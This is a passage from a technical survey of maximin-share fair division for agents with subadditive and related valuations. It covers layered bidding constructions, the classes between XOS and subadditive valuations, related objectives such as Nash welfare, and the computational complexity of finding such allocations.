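| 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1/14 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 1/30 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1/30 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1/30 |
| just above E₇ | 8 | 9 | 16 | 1/62 |

The guarantee α(n) stays at 1/30 from 17 agents up to E₇, which is 2^(2^(2^65,536)). Bidding alone would give 1/126 throughout this range. A subadditive agent's anyprice share is at most five times her maximin share, so the same allocations also give everyone at least α(n)/5 of her anyprice share, or 1/150 in this range.

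For practical numbers of agents, the new method saves no layers. The following table shows the largest number of agents that each method can leave unserved. The bidding columns use the older lemma for the first three layers.

| After layer | n = 10⁶, older lemma | n = 10⁶, bidding | n = 10¹⁰⁰, older lemma | n = 10¹⁰⁰, bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 5.0 × 10⁹⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁹⁹ |
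| 2 | 166,666 | 166,666 | 1.7 × 10⁹⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 3 | 23,809 | 23,809 | 2.4 × 10⁹⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁹⁸ |
| 4 | 553 | 1,340 | 5.5 × 10⁹⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁹⁷ |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 × 10⁹³ | 7.7 × 10⁷³ |
| 6 | – | – | 9.4 × 10⁸⁶ | 0 |
| 7 | – | – | 8.8 × 10⁷³ | – |
| 8 | – | – | 7.8 × 10⁴⁷ | – |
| 9 | – | – | 0 | – |

With a million agents, both methods need five layers. Bidding does worse in the fourth layer because each agent can make only ten trials, which leaves (3/4)¹⁰, or about 1/18, of the agents, while the older lemma leaves 1/43. Bidding overtakes the older lemma when n/u reaches about 60. With 10¹⁰⁰ agents, bidding needs six layers instead of nine, and its fifth layer leaves about as few agents as the older method's seventh.

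Feige's theorem rounds the multiplicity up to a power of two, so different numbers of layers can give the same guarantee. Five and eight layers both give D = 8, so the two methods guarantee the same 1/30 for every n from 1,806 to about 10⁵². The older method falls to 1/62 only for larger n. For 1,000 agents, the formula for α(n) understates the guarantee, since the older lemma needs only four layers and gives 1/14. The new bound is therefore an improvement only when n exceeds about 10⁵², but the constant-factor question is about all n.

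### Why the number of layers still grows

The proof guarantees that a single layer serves everyone only if the expected number of failures is below 1. Each agent then needs a number of trials proportional to log u, but she can make only about n/(4u). With a million agents, she has enough trials once about 8,000 or fewer agents remain. We could divide the million agents into 125 groups of 8,000 and give each group its own layer, but a good might then lie in 125 bundles. For general n, the number of groups would be of order log n, which again gives a guarantee of order 1/log n.

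Li and Sun avoid this by letting a layer fail for some agents and serving them later. Each layer raises n/u to a value roughly exponential in the old one, and layers are needed until n/u exceeds n, when no agents are left. If n/u starts at a constant such as 42, the number of layers needed grows like log* n.

A fixed number of layers would be enough if one layer could serve all the remaining agents once they were down to a fixed fraction of n, but the bidding argument cannot prove this. If n/42 agents remain, the highest rival bids can average almost 1/42 on each of an agent's bundles. She can spread her budget over ten trials and still compete on about half of the bundles, but with hundreds of trials, each bid would be too small. The theorem therefore allows a chance of failure that does not shrink as n grows, so the expected number of failures among n/42 agents can grow in proportion to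 n.

This is a limit of the proof, and no known instance requires more than one layer.

The number of layers may also overstate the overlap, since the few agents in the late layers each need goods from only one of their n MMS bundles. But Feige's theorem requires a limit on every good's multiplicity, and with up to nⁿ goods, the union bound may be too weak to rule out a good that is used in every layer.

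## Valuations between XOS and subadditive, and possible routes to a constant

The constant guarantee for XOS agents comes from supporting prices on single goods, which subadditive agents may lack. Bangachev and Weinberg defined a chain of classes between XOS and subadditive by requiring prices on groups of goods instead. Li and Sun used this chain to study how much structure beyond subadditivity is enough for a constant guarantee.

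### Prices on groups of goods

Let q be a whole number of at least 2. A valuation v is q-partitioning if, for every bundle S and every division of S into at most q groups, there are non-negative prices on the groups that satisfy two conditions:

- the prices of all the groups sum to v(S);
- the prices of any collection of groups sum to at most the value of their union.

The prices may depend on the bundle and the division. In the cost-sharing interpretation, the people sharing the bill live in q cities, and no set of cities would save money by buying the service on its own.

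With q = 2, the class consists of all subadditive valuations. If S is divided into C₁ and C₂, we can price C₁ at v(C₁) and C₂ at v(S) − v(C₁), which is at most v(C₂) by subadditivity. With q = m, every good can form its own group, so the class consists of the XOS valuations. The classes shrink as q grows because more divisions require prices.

Four goods are enough to separate the levels. Suppose an agent values all four together at x and every smaller non-empty bundle at 1. If we divide the goods into q groups, the prices of any q − 1 groups can sum to at most 1. Adding these limits over the q ways to leave out one group counts each price q − 1 times. Since all the prices together sum to x, this gives (q − 1)x ≤ q. Equal prices of x/q meet all the limits when x = q/(q − 1).

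| q | Largest possible x |
|---|---|
| 2 (subadditive) | 2 |
| 3 | 3/2 |
| 4 (XOS) | 4/3 |

With x = 3/2, the valuation is therefore 3-partitioning but not XOS. The same calculation separates each pair of neighboring levels for any number of goods.

### What separate removals cost at level q

Suppose we remove L disjoint parts from a bundle S, each time starting again from the full bundle. Li and Sun prove that, for a q-partitioning valuation, the L losses sum to at most

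max{1, L/q} · v(S).

If L ≤ q, we add any goods in S outside the L parts to one of them, which divides S into L groups. The groups that remain after a removal are worth at least the sum of their prices, so each removal reduces the value by at most the price of the removed group. These prices sum to v(S). If L > q, the q largest losses sum to at most v(S), so their average is at most v(S)/q, and each of the other losses is at most this average.

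This is the earlier bound of L/2 for subadditive valuations when q = 2 and L ≥ 2, and the deletion-loss lemma for XOS valuations when q ≥ L. The bound is tight. If m goods are worth q/(q − 1) together and every smaller non-empty bundle is worth 1, removing any one good lowers the value by 1/(q − 1). The m losses sum to m/(q − 1), which is m/q times the value of all m goods.

### Constants when q is proportional to n

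Suppose q ≥ n and every share is 1. Transferring whole MMS bundles, with values capped at 1, guarantees an improvement only for an agent who has less than 1/n. Li and Sun raise the 1/n to 1/2 by dividing the agents into two groups of nearly equal size and allocating all the goods separately within each group.

An agent with value below 1/2 would gain more than n/2 in total over the transfers of her n MMS bundles. Her group has fewer than n/2 other members, and each loses at most 1 over all the transfers, so some transfer raises the group's capped total. An allocation with the largest capped total therefore gives every member at least 1/2. Each good lies in at most two bundles, one per group, and Feige's rounding theorem turns 1/2 into a guarantee of 1/6.

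For q < n, each other agent may lose up to n/q, so the groups must be smaller. With d groups, everyone can get 1 − n/(qd) before rounding. More groups raise this value but also increase the overlap. With q = n/2, four groups give everyone 1/2, which rounding reduces to 1/14. For all q ≤ n, Li and Sun prove a guarantee of at least q/(11n − 5q). This stays above a positive constant whenever q/n does, regardless of the number of goods.

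For q > n, one group is enough. The 1/4 proof for XOS agents splits each MMS bundle into two pieces and compares 2n transfers, so it also works for q-partitioning valuations when q ≥ 2n. If q lies between n and 2n, the proof can split only q − n of the bundles, which gives a guarantee of 2(q − n)/(7q − 6n). This exceeds 1/6 when q > 6n/5.

| q | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| n/4 | 1/30 |
| n/2 | 1/14 |
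| n | 1/6 |
| 3n/2 | 2/9 |
| 2n or more | 1/4 |
| m (XOS) | 5/16 |

When there are more than 2n goods, the class with q = 2n contains valuations that are not XOS. Li and Sun leave open whether the reservation method that gives 5/16 can work with prices on groups. If it can, the constants for these classes might improve.

### Letting q grow more slowly than n

Li and Sun ask whether a constant is possible for some q that grows more slowly than n, such as q = √n. The grouping formula gives only about 1/(11√n) in that case, which is far worse than the general subadditive guarantee of order 1/log* n.

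Group prices can also shorten the layered construction. Suppose that only u ≤ q/2 agents are unserved, and each considers transfers of q of her n MMS bundles. An agent below 1/2 would gain more than q/2 in total, while each of the u − 1 others would lose at most 1, so one layer can serve all the remaining agents. The bidding layers only have to reduce the number of unserved agents from n to q/2, which takes about log*(n/q) layers and saves about one layer when q = √n. The number of layers stays bounded only if n/q does, so combining the two methods gives a constant only in the range that grouping already covers.

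Another idea is to replace each subadditive valuation with a q-partitioning one that never exceeds it, but this can lose a factor of about (log₂ q)/2. In the earlier example, the 1,023 strings of ten bits are worth 10 together. If q is at least 1,023, the replacement must have a separate price for every string, so it is XOS on these goods and values them together at less than 2. Raising q one step at a time does not help. Bangachev and Weinberg show that for a q-partitioning valuation, prices on q + 1 groups can always recover a fraction 1 − 1/q of the value, but the product of these fractions from q = 2 to q = n − 1 is only 1/(n − 1).

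### Choosing overlapping bundles all at once

The bounded-multiplicity multi-allocation that would give a constant-factor guarantee for all subadditive agents need not be built in layers. Some goods can exceed the multiplicity bound at first, because agents can discard goods that too many others hold. If an agent's bundle is worth 1/2 to her and the overused goods in it are together worth at most 1/4, then by subadditivity the rest is worth at least 1/4.

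Random choice almost achieves this. Suppose each agent draws one of her n MMS bundles at random. Each good in an agent's bundle then has fewer than one other holder on average, and the probability that it has at least d others is at most 1/d!, which is 1/120 for d = 5. By supporting prices, an XOS agent who discards all goods with five or more other holders loses at most 1/120 of her bundle's value on average.

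A subadditive agent can lose far more, because the overused goods may be correlated. For example, her bundle might consist of all non-zero 1,000-bit strings, worth 1,000 together. If she keeps only the strings in five random ground sets, each string remains with probability above 31/32, but what she keeps is worth at most 5. Feige's 2007 example against separate lotteries shows that overlaps between randomly drawn bundles can cause harmful correlations. A proof would have to show how to choose the bundles so that no agent suffers such a loss.

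### The limits of bidding games

Research on posted prices, where a seller sets a price for each good and buyers arrive one at a time, offers a simpler model of this problem. Bangachev and Weinberg analyze a related game between two players. The first draws a random set S of goods, and the second independently draws a random set T. Each player may include any given good with probability at most p. The first player keeps the goods in S that are not in T, and the second tries to minimize the expected value of what the first keeps.

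An XOS player can set p = 1/2 and choose all the goods or none with equal probability. Supporting prices then guarantee her at least a quarter of v(M) on average. For subadditive valuations, the best guarantee is only of order v(M)/log log m, even if p can depend on the valuation. For q-partitioning valuations, Bangachev and Weinberg prove a guarantee of order (log log q/log log m) · v(M).

They draw r = log₂ q independent copies of T. Sorting the goods of S by which copies contain them gives at most 2ʳ = q groups, so the condition on groups applies. If p is at most 1/16, each good lies in at least 7/8 of the copies with probability at most p^(r/2). The first player therefore keeps a constant fraction of her value unless she could get nearly as much from sets that contain each good with probability at most p^(r/2). We can repeat the argument with this smaller probability. After about log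 log m/log log q steps, the probability is so small that the sets are almost always empty, so the value must drop substantially in at least one step.

This limit does not apply to Li and Sun's one-bundle bidding lemma. The lemma's symmetry argument relies on both players capturing a good when their bids tie, but in the posted-price game neither player keeps a good that lies in both S and T, so the argument fails there.

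When many agents bid, Li and Sun's argument cannot guarantee that the last n/42 agents are served in a single layer for every n, and neither can any other strategy if we know only the total of the rivals' bids.

Suppose each of an agent's n MMS bundles is a single good. Let the highest rival bids on these goods be independent and exponentially distributed, with a mean just below 1/42. When n is large, the total of these bids is almost certainly within the rivals' combined budget of about n/42. A bid of b on one good loses with probability about e^(−42b). Since the agent's bids sum to at most 1, she loses every good with probability at least about e⁻⁴², or 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, however she divides her budget.

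This probability is tiny, but it does not shrink as n grows, so the union bound eventually fails. The singleton reduction would remove such valuable goods, but we can replace each one with many tiny goods, and the agent then needs half of them from the same bundle. If the rivals spread their bids evenly within each bundle, she can win half of it with half the money, and the exponent only doubles.

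A better proof would have to use the fact that the rivals are also agents trying to obtain bundles. Copying rivals' bids does use their behavior, but the proved bound on its probability of failure falls only in proportion to u/n.

### Nash welfare and the worst-off agent

Constant guarantees for subadditive agents already exist for other objectives, including Nash welfare, which is usually measured by the geometric mean of the agents' values. In *A Constant-Factor Approximation for Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, Dobzinski, Li and colleagues (2024) achieve about 1/375,000 of the largest possible geometric mean for any number of agents.

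They also start from Feige's method for total welfare, which can leave some agents with very little. In each round, they satisfy a constant fraction of the agents, using only a random part of the goods assigned to them. The remaining agents then divide the remaining goods. In an idealized example, half of the agents get 1/2 of their target value, a quarter get 1/4, an eighth get 1/8, and so on. The geometric mean of these fractions is

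(1/2)^(1/2) × (1/4)^(1/4) × (1/8)^(1/8) × … = 1/4.

With a million agents, however, the last ones get only about a millionth of their targets. A Nash welfare guarantee can still hold because so few agents are affected, but an MMS guarantee depends on the worst-off agent. The layered MMS proofs avoid this loss for late agents by putting all the goods back after each layer, but the bundles then overlap.

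The max-min objective (the Santa Claus problem) is closer to maximin shares because it maximizes the smallest value that any agent receives. A standard approach is to solve the configuration linear program, which gives fractional allocations like those in Feige's welfare method but uses only bundles that meet a target. In *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) turn these fractional allocations into integral ones with a loss of order √n. Bansal and Sviridenko had already shown that a loss of this order is sometimes unavoidable, even with additive valuations.

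MMS partitions provide a solution to this program, since each agent can put probability 1/n on each of her MMS bundles. But the instances of Bansal and Sviridenko show that the existence of a solution cannot by itself imply a constant. A proof also has to use the fact that, in the solution from MMS partitions, no agent uses any single good with probability above 1/n, whereas in a general solution one agent may depend entirely on a single good.

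The constant for Nash welfare also depends on the agents having similar weights. With unequal weights, Chen and colleagues show that the gap between the linear program and the best allocation can reach order √n for XOS agents but stays constant for submodular agents. Envy-freeness, where no agent prefers another's bundle to her own, does not guarantee a constant fraction of the maximin share either. Feige notes that even with submodular valuations, some envy-free allocations give only 1/n of the maximin share.

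### From lotteries to a single allocation

Lotteries already guarantee each subadditive agent at least half of her maximin share in expectation. This follows from a stronger guarantee of half the highest average bundle value she can get by dividing the items into n bundles, which is the benchmark in Feige's 2026 work on randomized allocations. No larger fraction of this benchmark can be guaranteed.

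If the method behind Feige's lottery guarantees a fraction ρ of the maximin share, each agent's expected value is at least

min{ρ/(2 + ρ), 1/4}

times the average-value benchmark. With ρ = 1/30, for example, the second fraction is 1/61. Any better MMS guarantee automatically improves this bound, but the lottery cannot supply the guarantee itself. If no agent finds a single good valuable enough to take at the start, it just runs the original method.

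The main obstacle is that different agents may do badly in different outcomes. The choice of benchmark is a smaller problem, since Feige proves that if no good is worth more than a fraction β of the average-value benchmark, the maximin share is at least (1 − β)/2 of that benchmark.

The union bound requires each agent's chance of failure to be below 1/n, which even Ezra and Garbuz's lottery for additive valuations does not guarantee.

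### What a counterexample would look like

Li and Sun say the main open question is whether a constant exists, and they do not predict the answer. An instance in which subadditive agents cannot all get half of their shares would need at least five agents and at least three different valuations. It would also need a good that matters to three or more agents, because Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis guarantee 1/2 when each good matters to at most two.

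We can describe such an instance without using numerical values. Call a bundle acceptable to an agent if it is worth at least half of her share. Adding goods to an acceptable bundle keeps it acceptable, and if we split one of her MMS bundles in two, at least one part is acceptable. Conversely, any choice of acceptable bundles with these two properties comes from a subadditive valuation. We give each non-empty bundle one of three values:

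- 1/3 if it is unacceptable;
- 2/3 if it is acceptable but is the union of two unacceptable bundles;
- 1 otherwise.

A counterexample to 1/2 therefore consists of n such families of acceptable bundles, one per agent, for which we cannot choose a bundle from each family so that the n bundles are disjoint.

With five agents, a counterexample needs at least 16 goods. No single good can be acceptable to any agent, because that agent could take it and leave, and the other four could then all get half of their shares. Every MMS bundle therefore contains at least three goods, so there are at least 15 goods, and if there are exactly 15, every MMS bundle is a triple. Any two goods from an agent's triple are acceptable to her, because the third is not. The agents can take such pairs in turn. Even the last agent finds one, because seven goods remain and at least two of them must come from the same one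 of her five triples.

An instance where the best achievable guarantee is below 5/16 must have at least one agent whose valuation is not XOS, and if the guarantee is below 1/6, at least one valuation must not be n-partitioning. Li and Sun guarantee 1/30 for up to 2^(2^(2^65,536)) agents, so any instance where 1/30 is not achievable must have more agents than that.

If a family of instances ruled out every constant factor, the largest q for which all valuations are q-partitioning would have to become a vanishing fraction of n, and the value of the MMS bundles would have to be spread over many goods.

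## Finding the allocations as opposed to proving they exist

Suppose two agents have the same additive valuation, and the values of the goods are whole numbers that sum to 2T. An MMS allocation always exists, because one MMS partition serves both agents. Finding it means splitting the goods as evenly as possible. The maximin share is T exactly when some set of goods is worth T. Deciding whether such a set exists is the Partition problem, which is NP-complete, so computing the share is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every instance in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. Finding an MMS allocation is just as hard, because the value of its less valuable bundle is the share.

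For two agents, this difficulty comes from large values. An algorithm can go through the goods one by one and list every possible total for the first bundle. Thirty goods worth at most 100 each give at most 3,001 totals, but if the values have thirty digits, there can be more than a billion. When the number of agents isn't fixed, the problem stays hard even with small values.

These limits don't affect the answer to the constant-factor question. If an algorithm always finds an α-MMS allocation, then α is a guarantee, however slow the algorithm is. The lack of a fast algorithm is not evidence that such allocations don't exist.

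### Deciding whether everyone can get a full share

When agents have different additive valuations, an MMS allocation may not exist, and deciding whether one does is hard. Gupta and Seetharaman (2026) determined the problem's exact complexity in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete*, more than a decade after Bouveret and Lemaître raised the question.

A simpler version of their proof turns any Partition problem into an instance with five agents. It starts from 19 goods that Kurokawa and colleagues placed in a 5 × 5 grid. The values are chosen so that five bundles can all be worth enough only if they are the five rows or the five columns. Gupta and Seetharaman add puzzle goods, whose values are the numbers in the Partition problem and sum to 2T. Three puzzle agents value these goods, and two row agents do not. Everyone's maximin share is τ, and the agents value the rows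 and columns of the grid as follows:

| | Rows 1 to 4, each | Row 5 | Columns 1 to 4, each | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row agents | τ | τ | τ − 1 | τ + 4 |
| Puzzle agents | τ − T | τ + 2T | τ | τ − 2T |

A puzzle agent can make every bundle worth at least τ by using the columns as bundles and adding all the puzzle goods to column 5. But an MMS allocation cannot use the columns, because both row agents would need column 5. If it uses the rows, at least two puzzle agents get rows worth τ − T, and each needs puzzle goods worth T. An MMS allocation therefore exists exactly when the puzzle goods can be split into two halves of equal value.

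Gupta and Seetharaman use a more elaborate puzzle to prove that the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, again with only five agents. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can repeatedly call a solver for NP problems. Here, the algorithm can use the solver to find each agent's share by binary search, then to check whether some allocation meets all the shares.

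Even checking a proposed allocation is co-NP-complete. We can show that it fails by finding one partition that proves some agent's share is higher than what she received, but to show that it succeeds we have to rule out all such partitions.

All these instances still have 7/9-MMS allocations, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time. The hard part is deciding whether a particular instance allows a fraction larger than 7/9.

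### Approximating the share

Finding an agent's MMS partition is a scheduling problem in which the goods are jobs and the bundles are identical machines. The share is the longest time for which all the machines can be kept busy. Amanatidis and colleagues therefore apply a 1997 scheduling algorithm by Gerhard Woeginger, which is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS). For any fixed ε > 0, it finds a partition whose worst bundle is worth at least 1 − ε times the share, in time polynomial in the numbers of agents and goods.

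The usual idea behind such schemes is to guess the share and treat large and small goods differently:

1. Call a good large if it is worth more than a fraction ε of the guess, and round the values of large goods down to a limited number of levels.
2. A bundle needs at most about 1/ε large goods to reach the guess. For fixed ε, there are therefore a limited number of patterns, each specifying how many large goods of each level a bundle contains. The algorithm only has to decide how many bundles follow each pattern.
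3. Fill the bundles with small goods. Each good is small enough that a bundle can stop just short of the guess without going over it.

The number of patterns grows very quickly as ε shrinks. *An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores* (2019) estimates that computing a 5/4-MMS allocation of chores with the best scheme then available could take more than 2^39,000 steps, even though an 11/9-MMS allocation always exists. The paper therefore gives a practical 5/4-MMS algorithm for chores with whole-number costs, which searches for a suitable bound on each agent's share instead of approximating the share closely.

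For goods, an approximate share is enough if we accept a slightly lower guarantee. An algorithm that guarantees 2/3 of a known share still guarantees nearly 2/3 of the true share if we give it a slightly lower value. Amanatidis and colleagues obtained 2/3 − ε in polynomial time this way, after also replacing a step that took time exponential in the number of agents. Ghodsi and colleagues used the same kind of approximation to reach 3/4 − ε, and Heidari and colleagues later used it to reach 10/13 − ε.

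A simpler option is to use the proportional share instead. Amanatidis and colleagues' 1/2 algorithm gives an agent any good worth at least half of her current proportional share, then recomputes the shares for the remaining agents and goods. When no such good is left, the remaining agents take turns picking their favorite goods. Each of them gets at least her proportional share minus the value of one good, and since every good is now worth less than half of that share, she gets more than half of it.

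### Lowering targets until everyone is served

Algorithms that guarantee more than 1/2 can start from the proportional share, but they cannot use it as a fixed target. Ezra and Garbuz credit Garg and Taki with the first strongly polynomial algorithm for 3/4, without any ε. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of agents and goods, not on how many digits the values have.

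The first version of the paper with the 7/9 guarantee gave an algorithm for 7/9 − ε. A later version, *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (Huang and Zhou, 2025), achieves the full 7/9. Its allocation algorithm takes a target for each agent, and any agent whose target is at most her maximin share gets at least 7/9 of that target, whatever the other agents' targets are. So if an agent gets less than 7/9 of her target, the target must be higher than her maximin share.

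The search starts with the proportional shares as targets. After a failed run, it lowers the target of each unserved agent and starts again with all the goods. The new target must not fall below the agent's unknown maximin share.

For example, suppose an unserved agent had a target of 45, so she accepted bundles worth at least 35, and the best bundle she rejected was worth 28. With any target above 36 and up to 45, she would have accepted and rejected the same bundles and again gone unserved. The algorithm always serves an agent whose target equals her share, so her share cannot lie in that range. The algorithm can therefore safely lower her target to 36, which is 9/7 of 28.

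Huang and Zhou prove that the search needs at most on the order of n⁵m⁴ runs and n⁷m⁵ steps in total. These bounds are polynomial, but for n = 10 agents and m = 50 goods, n⁷m⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁵. They are worst-case bounds, and many instances may need far fewer runs.

### Asking agents about bundles

An additive valuation of m goods is a list of m numbers, but a general valuation assigns a value to each of 2ᵐ bundles. With 40 goods, that is more than a trillion values, so an algorithm cannot read them all. Instead, the algorithm asks the agents questions, called queries, and the usual analysis counts each query as one step.

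| Query | What the algorithm provides | What the agent returns |
|---|---|---|
| Value query | a bundle | its value |
| Demand query | a price for each good | a bundle with the largest value minus price |
| XOS query | a bundle | an additive valuation that attains the bundle's value, and so supporting prices |

A demand query can require much more work from the agent than a value query, because she has to find the best of all bundles at the given prices.

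For submodular agents, Ghodsi and colleagues find 1/3-MMS allocations in polynomial time with value queries. Their existence proof chooses an allocation with the largest capped total, and the algorithm approaches such an allocation step by step. Suppose first that we know the shares and have scaled them to 1. If an agent has less than 1/3, the changes in the capped total from moving each good to her separately add up to more than 2/3. There are at most m such moves, so at least one raises the capped total by more than 2/(3m). The capped total never exceeds 2n/3, so the algorithm makes fewer than nm moves, which means fewer than 500 for 10 agents and 50 goods.

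For XOS agents, the algorithm has to find a whole set to move. The existence proof takes this set from the agent's MMS partition, which the algorithm does not know. Ghodsi and colleagues use a demand query to find a suitable set without it, with a target of 1/8 and a cap of 1/4:

1. Use XOS queries to calculate how much each good held by the other agents contributes to the capped total. These contributions sum to at most (n − 1)/4.
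2. Price each of those goods at 3n/(n − 1) times its contribution, and let the dissatisfied agent have her own goods for free. All the prices together are at most 3n/4, so at least one of her n MMS bundles costs at most 3/4. She values it at 1 or more, which leaves a surplus of at least 1/4.
3. Ask her a demand query at these prices. The bundle she returns has a surplus at least as large, so it is worth at least 1/4 to her.
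4. Take goods from this bundle in order of value for money until they are worth 1/4. After the singleton reduction, each good is worth less than 1/8, so the selected goods are worth less than 3/8, and their total price is no higher than that.

The choice of prices ensures that the other agents lose less than 1/8 − 1/(10n) in total. The recipient's capped value rises by more than 1/8, so each transfer raises the capped total by at least 1/(10n). About 2.5n² transfers are therefore enough.

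Ghodsi and colleagues had no approximation scheme for the shares of non-additive agents, so they also start with targets that are too high, setting each agent's first target to her value for all the goods. If the XOS procedure cannot find an improving transfer for an agent, her target must exceed her share by a factor of at least 1 + 1/(10n). They then divide her target by this factor and try again. With 10 agents, each reduction is about 1 percent, so lowering a target by a factor of 1,000 takes about 700 reductions.

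This method also approximates the share itself. If we run it with n copies of the same agent, the worst bundle is worth at least 1/3 of her share for a submodular valuation and 1/8 for an XOS valuation. These factors date from 2017 and are lower than the current existence guarantees of 10/27 and 5/16.

### The cost of the subadditive construction

Li and Sun present their proof for subadditive agents as an algorithm, but it relies on exhaustive search at several points. It takes the agents' MMS partitions as input, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding them. In each of the first three layers, it goes through partial allocations until it finds one that serves enough agents. With five agents and 20 goods, there are 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, partial allocations.

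The later layers use the bidding game. To bid on a bundle of s goods, a player places at most s chips on them, which she can do in "2s choose s" ways. This is the number of ways to pick s objects out of 2s:

| Goods in the bundle | Possible placements |
|---|---|
| 5 | 252 |
| 10 | 184,756 |
| 50 | about 10²⁹ |

The minimax theorem implies that the random strategy exists. To find it, Li and Sun solve a system of linear inequalities with one variable and one constraint for each placement. Solving this system may take time exponential in s.

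Once it has the bidding strategies, the algorithm goes through the possible outcomes of the random bids until it finds one that leaves few agents unserved. Sampling could replace this search with a small loss. The number of unserved agents is at most twice its average with probability at least 1/2, so a few random draws usually produce a suitable layer.

The final step, which makes the overlapping bundles disjoint, also uses exhaustive search. Feige's proof shows that good picking strategies exist but doesn't describe them, so Li and Sun's algorithm tries different ways to shrink the bundles until one meets the bound.

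### Bids that a computer can calculate

In a different bidding argument, agents copy their rivals' bids. The fixed-point theorem behind it gives no fast way to compute those bids, but *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* makes the argument efficient.

The paper instead simulates the bids recursively. To bid on a bundle A, the procedure draws a random tentative bundle for each agent and keeps only the goods that are also in A. It then calculates bids for each of these smaller sets in the same way. The bid on a good in A is 1 plus the highest bid it receives in any of the smaller sets.

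The recursion ends because each good appears, on average, in less than one of the tentative bundles drawn at each step. If the average is 0.9, a good appears in an expected 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 sets over the whole recursion. With demand queries, this gives an algorithm that runs in expected polynomial time and achieves nearly half of the maximum total welfare, matching Feige's earlier result. It also achieves nearly a sixth when buyers arrive one at a time and the algorithm knows only the distributions of their valuations.

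For maximin shares, the paper states without proof that a similar recursion can compute each layer of the older 1/log log n construction in polynomial time if the MMS partitions are given. The paper predates Li and Sun's result and does not make their bidding game efficient. A related procurement problem is also unsolved. The paper lists as an open question whether there is a polynomial-time constant-factor mechanism for a buyer with a fixed budget and a subadditive valuation.

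The older construction would be good enough for realistic numbers of agents, since the newer one improves the guarantee only above about 10⁵² agents. Turning the older construction into a complete polynomial-time algorithm would also require efficient ways to find suitable partitions and to make the overlapping bundles disjoint.
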